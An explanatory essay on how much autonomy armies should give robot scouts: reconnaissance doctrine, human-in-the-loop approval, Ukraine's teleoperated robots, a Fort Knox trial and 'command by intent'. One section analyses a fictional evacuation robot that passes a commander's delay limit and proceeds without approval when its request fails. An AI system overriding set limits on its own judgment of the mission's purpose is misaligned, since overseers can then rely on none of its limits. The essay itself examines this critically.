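# How much autonomy commanders should give to robot scouts, and where human control is kept

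## What a robot scout does and which decisions can be delegated

A robot scout is an unmanned ground vehicle that soldiers send ahead of them to find the enemy, routes and obstacles. It may carry a weapon. Soldiers operate or supervise it by radio from a crewed control vehicle that stays farther back. The robot's own software can also steer it, point its cameras and label what they pick up. As that software improves, commanders could leave more to it, but soldiers, engineers and lawyers disagree about how much they should leave to it and which decisions a person should keep.

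### What scouts are for

Robot scouts do reconnaissance, a job much older than robots. *FM 3-90* (2023), the US Army's tactics manual, defines it as a mission to obtain information about an enemy, or about the ground and weather of an area, by sight or other means of detection. Surveillance is similar, but a surveillance post watches from one place, while scouts go from place to place and check each one. A commander can send scouts along a route, to one spot such as a bridge or ridgeline, or through a whole zone. A zone takes longest because the scouts have to find every enemy force in it, work out where vehicles can drive, classify the bridges, and locate fords, mines and ways around whatever blocks the road.

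According to an older US Army manual, *Reconnaissance and Security Operations* (2015), scouts give the force behind them time to react, room to manoeuvre and protection against surprise. Scouts may also screen that force by spreading out along its front or flank to give early warning. The Army counts screening as security work. The Army trainers Carrier, Christy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reconnaissance and Security After ARSTRUC* that scouts on reconnaissance orient on the enemy and the terrain, while scouts on security orient on the force they protect.

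Good scouts mostly avoid fights, because they stop doing reconnaissance once they are in a fight they cannot break off. The US Army therefore prefers quiet watching to shooting, and it wants the smallest possible element to meet the enemy first so that the rest stay free to move. An uncrewed vehicle is an obvious candidate for that role. Scouts report exactly what they see and also what they do not see, because "no enemy at the ford" can matter as much to a commander as "two tanks at the ford". Reports go out of date quickly, so the commander should also state the latest time an answer would be useful.

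Drones cannot take over all of this. Ground scouts have a shorter reach than aircraft but can work in weather that stops aircraft from flying. At the training centre in Germany where Carrier and colleagues work, winter cold cut drone battery performance to less than 67 per cent of the advertised level.

Before scouts leave, their commander needs to tell them what to focus on, how fast and how aggressively to work, which enemies to engage or avoid, and when to break off or move. Carrier and colleagues report that commanders in training often fail to make this guidance clear, even to human scouts. They also report that the US Army is taking cavalry squadrons, its specialist scouts, out of its lighter brigades just as drones and ground robots arrive, which leaves fewer trained scouts to supervise them.

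### The decisions inside the job

Suppose a brigade plans to cross a river. A scout platoon with two control vehicles and four robot scouts has to search the far bank first. The control vehicles stop under cover on the near side, and the robots cross at a ford. After an hour, one robot reports a possible armoured vehicle in a tree line. Branches hide most of the object in the attached picture, so it could be a tank, a wreck, a decoy or a tractor.

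Several separate decisions led up to that report, and several more follow from it.

Developers made early progress on letting robot vehicles choose where to drive. At a 2004 workshop, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory gave figures for experimental vehicles, which appear in the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005). Over 600 kilometres of runs, the vehicles covered 93 per cent of the distance without help at one site and 96 per cent at an urban one, and a human intervention took one to three minutes. These figures do not measure whether the vehicle chose a path that an enemy would fail to notice, which is a large part of a scout driver's job. More recently, Overland AI (2026), a maker of such vehicles, described a month of training in which four of them worked with a US airborne brigade. On one route reconnaissance, a vehicle found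 obstacles ahead of the objective, and the engineers used this information to plan their breach. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figure for how often soldiers had to intervene.

Another decision is where to look, since a camera pointed at the tree line can't watch the road. Mistakes here are hard to catch because a stretch of bank that nobody searched looks the same on a map as an empty one. The reliability of a "no enemy" report therefore depends on how thoroughly the area was searched.

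A third decision is what an object is, which is easy to overlook because software decides it so quickly. A human scout can report a warm, boxy shape under the trees without identifying it. A program that returns "armoured vehicle" has made a judgement and passes it on to everyone who reads the report.

The robot or its crew must also decide what to report and when to transmit. Delay can make the information worthless, but armies search for each other's radio signals, and sending video may reveal the robot's position just when it has found a threat. It might be better to send a short text message immediately and the images once the robot is behind a rise.

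To turn "possible" into "confirmed", the robot could break cover for a better angle or launch a small drone. Either might show the enemy that someone is interested in this stretch of river. Whether that matters depends on the commander's plan. The US Army distinguishes stealthy reconnaissance, where detection would spoil the work, from forceful reconnaissance, where scouts may move openly and even fire to draw out information. A robot that breaks cover during stealthy reconnaissance risks losing the element of surprise for the whole brigade.

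Someone may want to call for fire, which means asking artillery or mortars to hit the tree line. An unarmed robot can take part in this, and the strike may be far more destructive than a gun mounted on the robot could be. The last decision, if the robot has a gun, is whether to shoot. This should be rare because, under doctrine, scouts should avoid direct fire unless they cannot get essential information another way.

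Mistakes in some of these decisions are much more serious than in others. A bad choice of path can lose the platoon a robot, but a shell can't be called back once it is fired. Decisions about fire also depend on the driving, looking and labelling, so the platoon leader can't simply hand those over and keep only the decisions about fire. An officer who approves artillery on the tree line relies on a label, a picture and an angle of view. If software chose all three, the approval is only as good as the software's choices.

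### Who acts and who approves

So a commander has to set a robot's autonomy separately for each decision. Engineers at the 2004 workshop split a robot's individual tasks into moving, looking, communicating and shooting. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, likewise treat autonomy as a spectrum that covers movement and other functions, such as sensing, identifying and engaging a target. A robot can be highly autonomous in its movement without having any autonomy over its weapons.

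Teleoperation and supervised autonomy differ in who does the work. Under teleoperation, a person continuously drives or aims the robot and sees through its cameras. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out the task while a person watches and can intervene. Two other terms describe whether the robot needs permission to act. With a human in the loop, the robot cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the robot acts unless a person who is watching stops it.

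The difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is what happens when nobody answers. If the crew in the control vehicle is busy with another robot, or the radio fails for a minute, the action goes ahead with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop. When the action is firing, a robot with a human on the loop comes close to what the US Department of Defense means by an autonomous weapon, one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

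A platoon leader at the river might choose these settings for each robot:

| Decision | Who does the work | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where to drive | Robot, inside a boundary on the map | Watches, and teleoperates if the robot gets stuck |
| Where to look | Robot, over sectors in the plan | Watches, and can point the camera elsewhere |
| What an object is | Robot proposes a label | Checks the image before anyone relies on the label |
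| What to report and when to transmit | Robot sends short text reports | On the loop: can order radio silence |
| Whether to break cover or launch a drone | Robot, after approval | In the loop |
| Whether to call for fire | Soldier | Decides and sends the request |
| Whether to shoot | Soldier, by teleoperation | Aims and fires |

Another leader could reasonably let the robot move to a better angle by itself and hold its reports if the enemy were good at locating radios, since each request for approval is also a transmission. The boundary on the map is a delegation limit, a bound set in advance beyond which the robot must ask. A limit can also be a length of delay or a level of risk. Settings may change during the mission, as when an operator steers a robot out of a ditch and then lets it drive on.

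### Command is more than control

Armies have long let others carry out a task while one person answers for it, so their vocabulary is useful here. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian military doctrine, in which command has five elements. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. Control is a narrower authority that covers part of what subordinates do and concerns the carrying out of orders.

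At the river, the platoon leader can give up much of the control and remain in command. The robot's software may pick the path and time the reports, but if the robot mistakes a tractor for a tank, the platoon leader still answers for having sent it out with those settings. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this holds in general, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of such a machine. An army can therefore identify whom to hold accountable, but that person may not know enough about the software to choose the settings well. Much of the disagreement about delegation is about whether they do.

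The word "control" causes some confusion because people who write about military AI also use "human control" more broadly, to mean a person's ability to understand, direct or stop a machine. Hepworth and colleagues point out that control in this sense does not require teleoperation. A supervisor who sees enough, early enough, and has a working way to intervene may have it without steering the robot.

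### Two cancelled programmes, and the robots of 2026

The US Army has twice planned large combat robots, and both programmes were cancelled. Future Combat Systems, a network of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, was to include armed robots of 10 to 15 tons. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a report by Congress's auditors, the Secretary of Defense cancelled the programme's vehicles in April 2009, partly because he thought they did not reflect the lessons of close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Robotic Combat Vehicle came a decade later and was closer to the robot at the river. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes it as a "scout" and "escort" for crewed fighting vehicles. Operators would ride in those vehicles, and the Army hoped that one operator might eventually handle several robots. The Army gave it up in May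 2025 because of complexity and rising cost. By that August, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* (2026), a conference organiser's page, the Army had resumed the effort and was looking for commercial vehicles at no more than $650,000 each.

The robots that armies have in 2026 are more modest. US progress has come mainly in load carriers and small robots, according to Shephard Media's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options*. The newest American prototyping efforts are for resupply and breaching obstacles. In an October trial in Morocco, a small US robot carried six sensors that it could drop to warn of drones, according to Indian Defense News' *FireAnt Robot Lays Ground Sensor Network To Spot Incoming Enemy Drones* (2026), but the Army has announced no plan to buy that version. Ukraine is the main exception. In *Robotic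 Ground Combat and Future War*, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan (2026) puts its April 2026 order at 50,000 ground robots. Shephard Media's *Clearer military requirements could unlock UGV market growth* judges that armies elsewhere, apart from Israel's, have adopted such vehicles slowly and haphazardly.

### Three positions

Most armies can therefore still choose how to set these machines up, and there are broadly three views on how to do it. The first is close human control, in which a person studies the picture of the tree line, judges it and approves the robot's next action. The second is command by intent. The platoon leader tells the robot the purpose of the search and its delegation limits, much as a good commander briefs a human subordinate, and the robot sends a request only when it reaches a limit. The third view is that the robot should take at least some actions without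 waiting for approval, because the vehicle in the trees may have moved or fired before anyone replies.

The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about things that engineers and trainers can test. They can test whether the two control vehicles can share what a robot's camera picks up, and whether one crew can hand the robot to the other without losing the target. They can also work out what a robot on the far bank should do when its radio link fails, and how many robots a tired crew can watch from a moving vehicle. They can measure how often a report of "possible armoured vehicle" is right, and whether the crew knows that rate. Field trials cannot settle the legal and policy question of who is responsible if the suspected vehicle was a farmer on a tractor.

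## The case for close human control

People who favour close human control want a person to judge what a robot scout has found before anything irreversible happens. They disagree about how much else a person should do. Some want an operator to drive each robot and aim its cameras and gun by teleoperation. Others would let the robot drive and search by itself, as long as a person approves every shot. Ukraine's army mostly relies on teleoperation and has used it in battle. The US military tried having a person approve every shot at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in October 2026.

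### The argument

Supporters of both arrangements make the same three claims: combat requires judging context, machines misread scenes, and someone must be accountable for the use of force.

The claim about context is that the right response to an object often depends on facts its image doesn't show. Ryan quotes a Ukrainian corps commander as saying that Russian units "surrendered in groups" during Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine's 2026 offensive around the town of Lyman. An armed robot there might meet six men with rifles walking towards it along a track. They could be Russians attacking or surrendering, or Ukrainian infantry returning early. An operator who has just heard on the radio that a nearby position is surrendering has a reason to wait. Software trained only to recognise armed soldiers would not take that report into account unless engineers had also found a way to feed it the radio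 traffic and make its response depend on it.

This is a good argument for having a human decide whether to shoot. It is weaker for driving, since clearing mines from a lane requires very little information about anyone's intentions. It also depends on which human decides. An operator several kilometres away sees the track through a camera and may know less about the battle than the platoon leader, so the decision may belong with the platoon leader.

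The second claim, that machines misread scenes, gets some support from their developers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has spent about five years on off-road driving software in a programme called RACER. In DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), the programme manager, Stuart Young, says that earlier systems needed weeks of retraining for a new environment and that RACER's needs a day. That is a large improvement, but the software can still need retraining when the ground changes. An enemy who is trying to hide is probably harder to recognise than a ditch.

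People misread pictures too, though, so a human check only helps if the person catches mistakes that the software makes. In an invented example, the software sends an operator 100 alerts, of which 90 are real targets and 10 are tractors or wrecks. If the operator catches eight of the ten mistakes but also rejects one real target in ten, wrong shots fall from ten to two and nine real targets escape. Most people would accept that trade to avoid shelling a farmer. But the benefit shrinks if the operator and the software make the same mistakes, which could easily happen when branches cover most of the object. It shrinks further if operators get used to accepting whatever the software flags.

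The claim about responsibility is weaker than it first appears. If Hepworth and colleagues are right that human decisions always lie behind such a machine, a commander answers for a shot even when nobody approved it individually. Individual approval is still valuable because it adds a person who decided about that particular target at that moment, could have refused, and can later tell an investigator what they saw. But a junior soldier who had a few seconds and one poor image may then take the blame for a fault in the software or the plan.

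These claims make a stronger case for having a person decide on the use of force than for having a person steer the robot. The case for steering is more practical, because teleoperated robots already do useful work in a war.

### Ukraine's teleoperated robots

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village in the Kharkiv region, with dozens of ground robots and small drones that pilots flew using onboard cameras. According to Ryan, the robots' jobs included surveillance, mine clearing and firing machine guns. He considers the attack one of the more significant examples of drone combat in the war, but does not call it fully autonomous, because the vehicles needed human operators.

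By Operation Vivaldi, which Ukraine made public in September 2026, robots were doing many more jobs. Ryan has collected reports of robots that scouted for soldiers and for other robots, jammed or deceived the enemy, guarded flanks, laid and cleared mines, carried supplies and brought back the wounded. Some fired grenade launchers, and others drove up to a target and exploded. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, which ran the offensive, also used heavy drones to carry ground robots to the flanks and rear of Russian positions, where they attacked drones and drone control posts. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* reports the corps' claim that this had never been done before. According to Playtech's *Roboții intră în prima linie în Ucraina*, a Romanian summary of Ars Technica's reporting, the drones dropped robots full of explosives more than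 ten kilometres behind the Russian positions.

Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles* reports that robots cleared 30 kilometres of routes near the village of Shandryholove, including a very difficult section that took two nights. The corps estimates that two companies of sappers, the soldiers who normally clear mines, would have needed a week, and says no sappers were hurt. Robots now remove about 60 per cent of the anti-personnel mines in the corps' area. One crew with a robot can also lay mines along up to 200 metres of ground in a day.

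All of these figures come from the corps, which has reason to present its robots well, and the comparison with the sappers is an estimate. The figures also leave out how many robots the corps lost and how many soldiers it needed to run them. Soldiers remained essential to the offensive. Axe (2026) points out in *Armored assaults aren't dead* that robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers near Lyman, but infantry in armoured trucks had to ride in and hold the ground.

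People still control most of these machines closely. Playtech reports that human operators control the corps' robots. Two retired US soldiers, Colonel Dave Rowland and Command Sergeant Major Brian Hester, looked at Ukraine's use of ground robots for supply and casualty evacuation. According to Natalie Oliverio in Military Times, they found that most of the robots are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy.

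Cost is probably one reason. In 2023, Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who then ran the US Army's office for rapid development of new technology, told C4ISRNET that off-road autonomy was "still hard" and needed relatively expensive sensors. He did not want to build a robot so expensive that soldiers would be reluctant to risk it. That problem is worse for an army that packs robots with explosives and uses each one once. Ukraine has also ordered ground robots by the tens of thousands, so a few thousand dollars of extra sensors on each would be a large expense in total. The driving itself may be less of an obstacle now, because RACER's vehicles have since driven cross-country without GPS or maps prepared in advance.

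Another likely reason is that many of the jobs suit a remote driver. A supply run repeats a route that the operator already knows, and if the robot gets stuck, the operator can see why and try something else. Jamming is a reason to give robots more autonomy, since a teleoperated robot is of little use once its link fails.

Ukraine's experience therefore shows that a robot can take over a lot of dangerous work without much autonomy. It is weaker evidence that a person should do the driving. If Ukrainian units use teleoperation mainly because it is cheap, they may drop it when sensors get cheaper. Nobody has published a comparison with self-driving robots on the same missions, so those robots might have done better. Mine clearing also differs from scouting in that an operator finds out fairly quickly whether a lane is clear, but may never find out that a scout robot drove past a hidden tank.

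### The Fort Knox trial

RACER's developers want to remove the remote driver. In 2021 they set out to write driving software that could run on any vehicle with suitable sensors and electronic controls. In November 2025, a reconnaissance squadron that plays the enemy at the US Army's National Training Center in California sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise. According to DARPA, Stuart Young argues for this use because human scouts would otherwise have to go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory.

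The trial at Fort Knox on 15 October 2026 added targets and a simulated weapon. US European Command, which is responsible for American forces in Europe, had asked for it. According to Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, the command wanted to know whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops and locate enemy forces without exposing soldiers. The organisers chose Fort Knox partly because its ground resembles parts of Europe. The US Army published its own article about the trial on 22 October, and the Spanish news site Okdiario retells it at length in *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. The trial went roughly like this:

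1. An operator received a simulated warning of a threat, based on satellite images.
2. The operator gave the mission to a team of four vehicles. To set a route, an operator only had to mark a grid over a corridor that vehicles could pass through, and the vehicles then steered with their own sensors.
3. One vehicle drove up a hill and searched for targets while the other three waited behind it.
4. Halfway up, the lead vehicle detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders.
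5. The operator received the detection as an image cropped from what the robot had seen.
6. Two more vehicles drove forward to cover the lead vehicle.
7. With the operator's approval, a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away on a nearby hill.
8. The last vehicle moved up as the lead vehicle reached the top.

Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, told the Army's reporter that the vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously, but "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. This arrangement gives the robots more freedom than the platoon leader at the river allowed, because there a soldier aimed and fired the gun by remote control.

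Press accounts differ on some details. Tom's Hardware says "European allies" requested the trial, while Campbell and Slayton name US European Command. Okdiario describes a closed box on the lead vehicle containing a drone that could have flown ahead to look at the target or attack it. In Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*, a Romanian summary of a Business Insider report, the closed box with the drone inside is the target that the robot found. The difference matters because a plain box in the open and a camouflaged vehicle are very different tests of the software. It is also unclear whether the rocket hit the object that the lead vehicle had detected. Digi24 implies that it did, while Okdiario, like Campbell and Slayton, mentions only "a target".

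The cropped image is the most important detail in the case for close control. A small picture takes less time to send and directs the operator's attention to the right place, but cropping removes the surroundings, which often settle the question, according to the earlier claim about context. A cropped picture of a vehicle under trees looks the same whether or not there is a farmhouse 20 metres to the left. Gregory told the Army that the operator has total control over what to do with what the robots see. However, the software determines what the operator sees, unless the operator can also call up the full view or move the camera.

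Requiring an operator to approve every shot also does nothing about targets the software misses, because the operator is never asked about them. A person who teleoperates the robot and watches the whole video might notice them. The worst mistake for an armed robot may be to shoot the wrong thing, but for a scout it may be to drive past an enemy and leave the brigade believing that the far bank is empty. A commander who insists on approving shots therefore still needs a way to catch missed targets, such as sending another robot over the same ground or having someone review the video.

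### What one successful run can show

Okdiario notes that nobody has published data on hits, misses or response times from the Fort Knox trial. But according to the Army, it was the first time the whole system had worked, from a satellite image to vehicles on the ground. Until then, the team had tested separate parts and combinations of parts at the companies' own sites. Complicated systems often fail where the parts join, so one complete run is a real engineering result.

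One successful run is very weak evidence of how often the system works. Suppose that each run has the same chance of success. A system that fails 19 times out of 20 would still succeed in a single run one time in 20. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, testers would need about 59 runs in a row without a failure. Even that would only cover conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy would try to create different ones. A demonstration for visitors, such as the one at Fort Knox for about two dozen people, is also a poor sample, because organisers naturally choose a scenario they expect to work.

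A test of the human check would also need objects on the range that the operator ought to refuse, such as a tractor, a wreck or a group of soldiers with their hands up. Without wrong detections, an operator who approves everything would score as well as one who thinks carefully. Testers would count how often the software wrongly flagged such objects, how often the operator refused them, and how long the operator took. They would also have to hide real targets and count how many the software never reported.

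DARPA plans another trial in December 2026, with soldiers, to collect their opinions. Soldiers may well notice problems that engineers have missed, for instance that the cropped image is too small to read in a moving vehicle, but their opinions would not replace error rates.

### Where the US Army draws the line

The Army's stated approach is to let machines take the risk of meeting the enemy first and to leave ethical decisions to soldiers. "We should never again trade blood for first contact," General James Rainey told soldiers in a 2023 speech reported by C4ISRNET. He then led Army Futures Command, which planned the Army's future equipment. Using a river crossing as his example, he argued that the soldiers on the assault bridge should not be the ones who discover where the enemy is. He added that the Army was "never going to offload" ethical decision-making in combat onto a robot.

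Rainey's rule is easy to apply to the decision to fire but harder to apply to earlier ones. If only the final approval counts as an ethical decision, software can make most of the decisions before it without breaking the rule.

The Army has tried to build units on this principle, called human-machine integrated formations, which combine soldiers and robots under one commander. In *Human-Machine Integration*, Young and Winstead (2025) describe the first such platoon, which an experimental infantry company set up at Fort Moore, Georgia, after the Army selected the company in September 2023. Five of the platoon's 18 soldiers ran its drones, and nine ran its ground robots. For each of the three armed ground robots, one soldier drove and another operated the machine gun. Unarmed robot dogs, also remotely controlled, looked into places the soldiers could not see. In an attack, the section leader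 told the gunners how fast to fire, as a leader does with ordinary machine-gun teams.

The robots formed their own line in front of the soldiers and, in exercises, drew enemy fire away from them. The main timing problem was that the lead rifle platoon often opened fire before the robots had met the enemy, and so lost the advantage of sending them ahead. Young and Winstead also report that the ground robots had a short control range, which the platoon could extend by relaying the signal through a drone. Soldiers became proficient with the equipment in about a week and mastered it, including repairing faults, in about two. These results suggest that ordinary infantry can learn teleoperation quickly, but three armed robots kept a third of the platoon's soldiers busy.

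The Army wants to reduce the number of soldiers each robot needs. In *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024), Colonel Scott Shaw, who worked on future equipment at Fort Moore, explained that some robots needed two soldiers each and that the Army was working towards one soldier for many robots. Nobody can teleoperate many robots at once, so this goal means moving away from teleoperation. A soldier could still approve every shot, provided that the requests do not all arrive at the same time.

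In October 2025, the Army merged the organisation that Rainey led with its training command, and he was due to retire at the end of that month, according to Military Times' *Inside the US Army's new modernization mega-command* (2025). A successor, the Futures and Concepts Command, kept that name for less than a year. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October 2026. Less than two weeks later, General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, announced that the Futures and Concepts Command would take on the new name and role.

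Telle also told the Army's purchasing chief to prioritise several kinds of autonomous system, including ones for reconnaissance and finding targets, and to field them by fiscal year 2028. According to Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command*, a three-star general will lead the command, and its first projects include an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company in III Corps. That company will probably be the Army's most direct test of robot scouts. The reported orders cover purchasing, staffing and unit structure, but not which decisions the company's robots will make.

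So far, the Army's trials have kept to Rainey's line. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield* describes an exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in August 2026, in which soldiers tested drones and robots that help to breach obstacles. The equipment included a turret for stopping enemy drones, and Military Times reports that a person had to authorise its use. A fast drone leaves very little time for that, so this is one of the harder places to keep a person in the loop. An exercise on a range can't show whether soldiers could authorise the turret quickly enough in a real attack.

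### Ukraine and Russia compared

The Ukrainian army has a similar arrangement. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, said in a public address carried by Censor.NET that drones and ground robots always go ahead of the infantry in an assault, which is almost exactly Rainey's rule about first contact. In Ukraine, however, human control over force follows from having a human driver, because the person who steers an armed robot can usually fire its weapon too. American planners want to remove the driver, so they need a separate rule to keep the decision to fire with a human.

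Russia's army also uses ground robots. Ryan reports that both sides have used them for surveillance, mine laying, resupply and evacuation of the wounded, and that Russian forces have turned old tanks into remote-controlled bombs. These bombs keep a person in the loop, but probably more because remote control is cheap and available than because of any view about ethics. Teleoperation by itself doesn't make the use of force careful.

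How well close control works also depends on how an army organises its operators. Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of US Army forces in Europe and Africa, said in September 2026 that Ukraine and Russia had created whole brigades and separate forces for unmanned systems, while the US Army has chosen to spread them across all its units (Military Times, *LaNeve to industry*, 2026). The US Army had recently closed a 600-member experimental drone battalion in Europe, which concerned some members of Congress. A specialist brigade can train full-time operators who look at robot images every day and learn what a wreck or a decoy looks like. In an ordinary platoon, the person who approves the shot may be a rifleman with a week or two of training and many other duties. The US Army is adding positions for drone and robotics specialists to its units, which should help if there are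 enough of them.

The most serious practical objection to close control is that it does not scale. Rowland and Hester, the retired soldiers who studied Ukraine's robots, argue that a brigade cannot use autonomous systems in large numbers if every vehicle needs a soldier to control it continuously. They expect soldiers to move from operating one robot to supervising several, and eventually to commanding whole formations by mission command, in which a leader states the purpose and limits and leaves the method to the subordinate. Supporters of close control can accept much of this for driving and searching and still insist that a person approve each shot. They would then have to show that the person has enough time, and knows enough about the situation, to refuse.

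## The case for commanding robots by intent

A person who approves a robot scout's actions one at a time must be available whenever the robot needs approval. Supporters of command by intent would have that person do more of the thinking beforehand, when setting the robot's purpose and the limits on what it may do without approval. Armies already command people this way, but military writers disagree about whether machines can be commanded this way too.

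### How mission command works among people

Soldiers call this approach mission command. Hepworth and colleagues, who want to extend it to robots, trace it to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. The US, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand forces say they follow it too, although Western armies differ considerably in how they practise it.

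The parts of mission command are easiest to see with a human subordinate. Suppose the platoon leader at the river sends a sergeant to search the far bank instead of a robot. The sergeant needs to know the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state, such as "The brigade crosses at the ford at 5 a.m. Search the far bank without being noticed. By 4 a.m. we need to know whether anything there can fire on the crossing." Under Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use for their definitions, mission command is impossible without such a statement.

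The sergeant receives mission orders, which specify a result but not the steps, such as "find out what is in the tree line" rather than "go 200 metres along the hedge and look left."

Disciplined initiative matters when something happens that the order did not cover. If the sergeant finds fresh mines at the ford, he can see that the crossing is in danger even though nobody mentioned mines, and he can start looking for another ford. Australian doctrine treats this as a duty, so a sergeant who waits for instructions has not done his job. The initiative is disciplined because it has to serve the commander's intent and stay within its bounds.

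The platoon leader also has to accept some risk and say how much. Doing nothing carries risk too, since a sergeant who never goes near the tree line is safe but leaves the brigade uninformed. Finally, mission command depends on mutual trust. The leader gives the sergeant latitude because the sergeant has done this kind of task well before, and the sergeant uses it because he expects the leader to back him if a reasonable decision turns out badly.

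According to The Strategy Bridge's *Warbot Ethics*, how much latitude commanders give a subordinate depends on the mission, the subordinate's abilities, the risks, the area and the presence of civilians. Giving a robot narrow limits would therefore not be entirely new, because a new sergeant gets narrow limits too.

### Why command instead of control

Much of the debate over military robots has been about meaningful human control, the demand that a person understand a system's use of force well enough, and early enough, to direct or stop it. Hepworth and colleagues want to replace this with meaningful human command, in which a person sets the intent and limits and leaves the execution to the machine.

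One of their reasons is that close supervision depends on a good radio link, which an enemy will try to jam or break into. A robot that needs constant oversight therefore gives the enemy more ways to attack. They also argue that armies want autonomy partly to sense, decide and act faster than an opponent, and lose that advantage if the robot keeps waiting for a person. More generally, they find it paradoxical to build an autonomous machine and then restrict it until it has little autonomy left.

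Their other main reason is that armies already assign responsibility through command, and soldiers already know how to state a purpose and an end state. A commander who gives a robot its orders in the same form can use existing doctrine and an existing chain of responsibility. Under a new theory of control, armies would have to build both.

The argument about radio links is the strongest of these for robot scouts, which work far from their crews and may give away their position by transmitting. The argument about speed is weaker at the river, where the brigade does not cross until 5 a.m. and a two-minute delay in approving a detour may not matter.

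Hepworth and colleagues also make control and command sound more different than they are. They write that meaningful human control assumes "a micro-management approach", but their own definition of it lets a supervisor oversee a robot without steering it. Meaningful human command also needs plenty of controls, including tested limits on behaviour, regular reports and points at which the robot must ask. The practical difference is that under control the person keeps watching between requests and can step in, while under command they may be planning the next move or talking to brigade headquarters. With four robots, this frees a lot of time, but nobody may be watching when one of them drives past a hidden tank.

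Devitt had already introduced the term in 2023, with a different meaning. As Hepworth and colleagues describe it, Devitt's idea was based on advance care directives, in which patients say what treatment they want if they later cannot speak for themselves. A commander would similarly approve a set of well-bounded actions for a range of situations before sending the machine out. Hepworth and colleagues instead want the machine to work out its actions from the commander's purpose.

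### The evacuation robot

Hepworth and colleagues test their idea on a fictional ground robot that evacuates a wounded soldier. A munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out evacuation by aircraft. Sending soldiers with the casualty would take them out of the battle, so the commander gives the job to the robot.

The commander briefs the robot aloud, and it offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground and carries the highest risk of detection. The second runs off-road, partly under trees, with a moderate risk of detection and a chance that debris blocks the way. The third is well hidden but slow and steep, and it could exhaust the robot's energy. For each route, the robot estimates the travel time, the chance of detection, the energy needed and the chance of a breakdown. The commander picks the partly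 covered route and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If its exposure rises above normal limits, the robot must report at once. If it leaves the planned route and this adds more than 5 per cent to the total travel time, it must "notify me with a recommendation". The robot repeats the mission and its main limits to the commander in what soldiers call a back brief.

On the way, the robot detects that it is raising more dust than expected. It decides alone to slow down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and sends a short message to the commander, who agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The best way round would add 7 per cent, so the robot asks for guidance, but the message fails because the robot is in a radio dead zone. It sends a second message saying that it is going ahead, and starts the detour. The commander receives this message when the robot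 is partway round, and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues consider this a good example of disciplined initiative, but they also write that the detour was originally unapproved and that the robot exceeded its risk threshold. Whether it disobeyed depends on how one reads the order. "Notify me with a recommendation" does not explicitly require waiting for approval. A soldier would probably take it as a request to wait if possible, but a program might interpret it as permission to send a message and drive on. Since the robot's first message had failed, it also could not confirm that it had notified anyone.

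The 5 per cent limit is also ambiguous. On a one-hour journey, the limit is three minutes, the slowdown adds one to two minutes and the detour adds about four. It is unclear from the order whether the robot should add these delays together. If it should, the total is about 9 to 10 per cent, nearly twice the limit. Read literally, the limit also applies only when the robot leaves its route, so it could travel along the planned track at half speed without having to ask.

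The detour itself was sensible. Waiting behind the tree would also have taken time, and there was no reason to expect the radio to recover there. A human driver who sat still until the casualty's condition worsened would deserve criticism.

But the rule behind the decision is risky. The robot relaxed a limit because its software determined that the purpose of the mission required it. If it can do so with any limit, the commander cannot rely on any of them. The problem looks small in the story because the casualty is stable, the detour is short and the commander approves. Suppose the detour crossed ground where a neighbouring unit had orders to fire on any vehicle, and only the commander knew this. The robot would have had the same reason to take it, and the casualty might have died.

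I would call the detour disciplined initiative under a badly written order. The commander should have said which limits the robot could pass if nobody answered.

### An order for the robots at the river

At the river, the platoon leader could give the four robots the same statement of intent that the sergeant received and add a rule for silence to each limit. The figures here are invented:

| Matter | What the robot may do alone | When it must ask | If nobody answers |
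| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route and speed | Change either, if all its delays together stay under 15 minutes | Before adding more delay | Take the best covered route and report later |
| Area | Search anywhere inside the boundary on the map | Before leaving the boundary | Stay inside |
| Exposure | Move under cover to get a better view | Before breaking cover or launching a drone | Stay hidden and keep watching |
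| Reports | Send short texts, including which ground it has not searched | Before sending video | Store the video |
| Force | Nothing | A soldier makes every decision | Do nothing |

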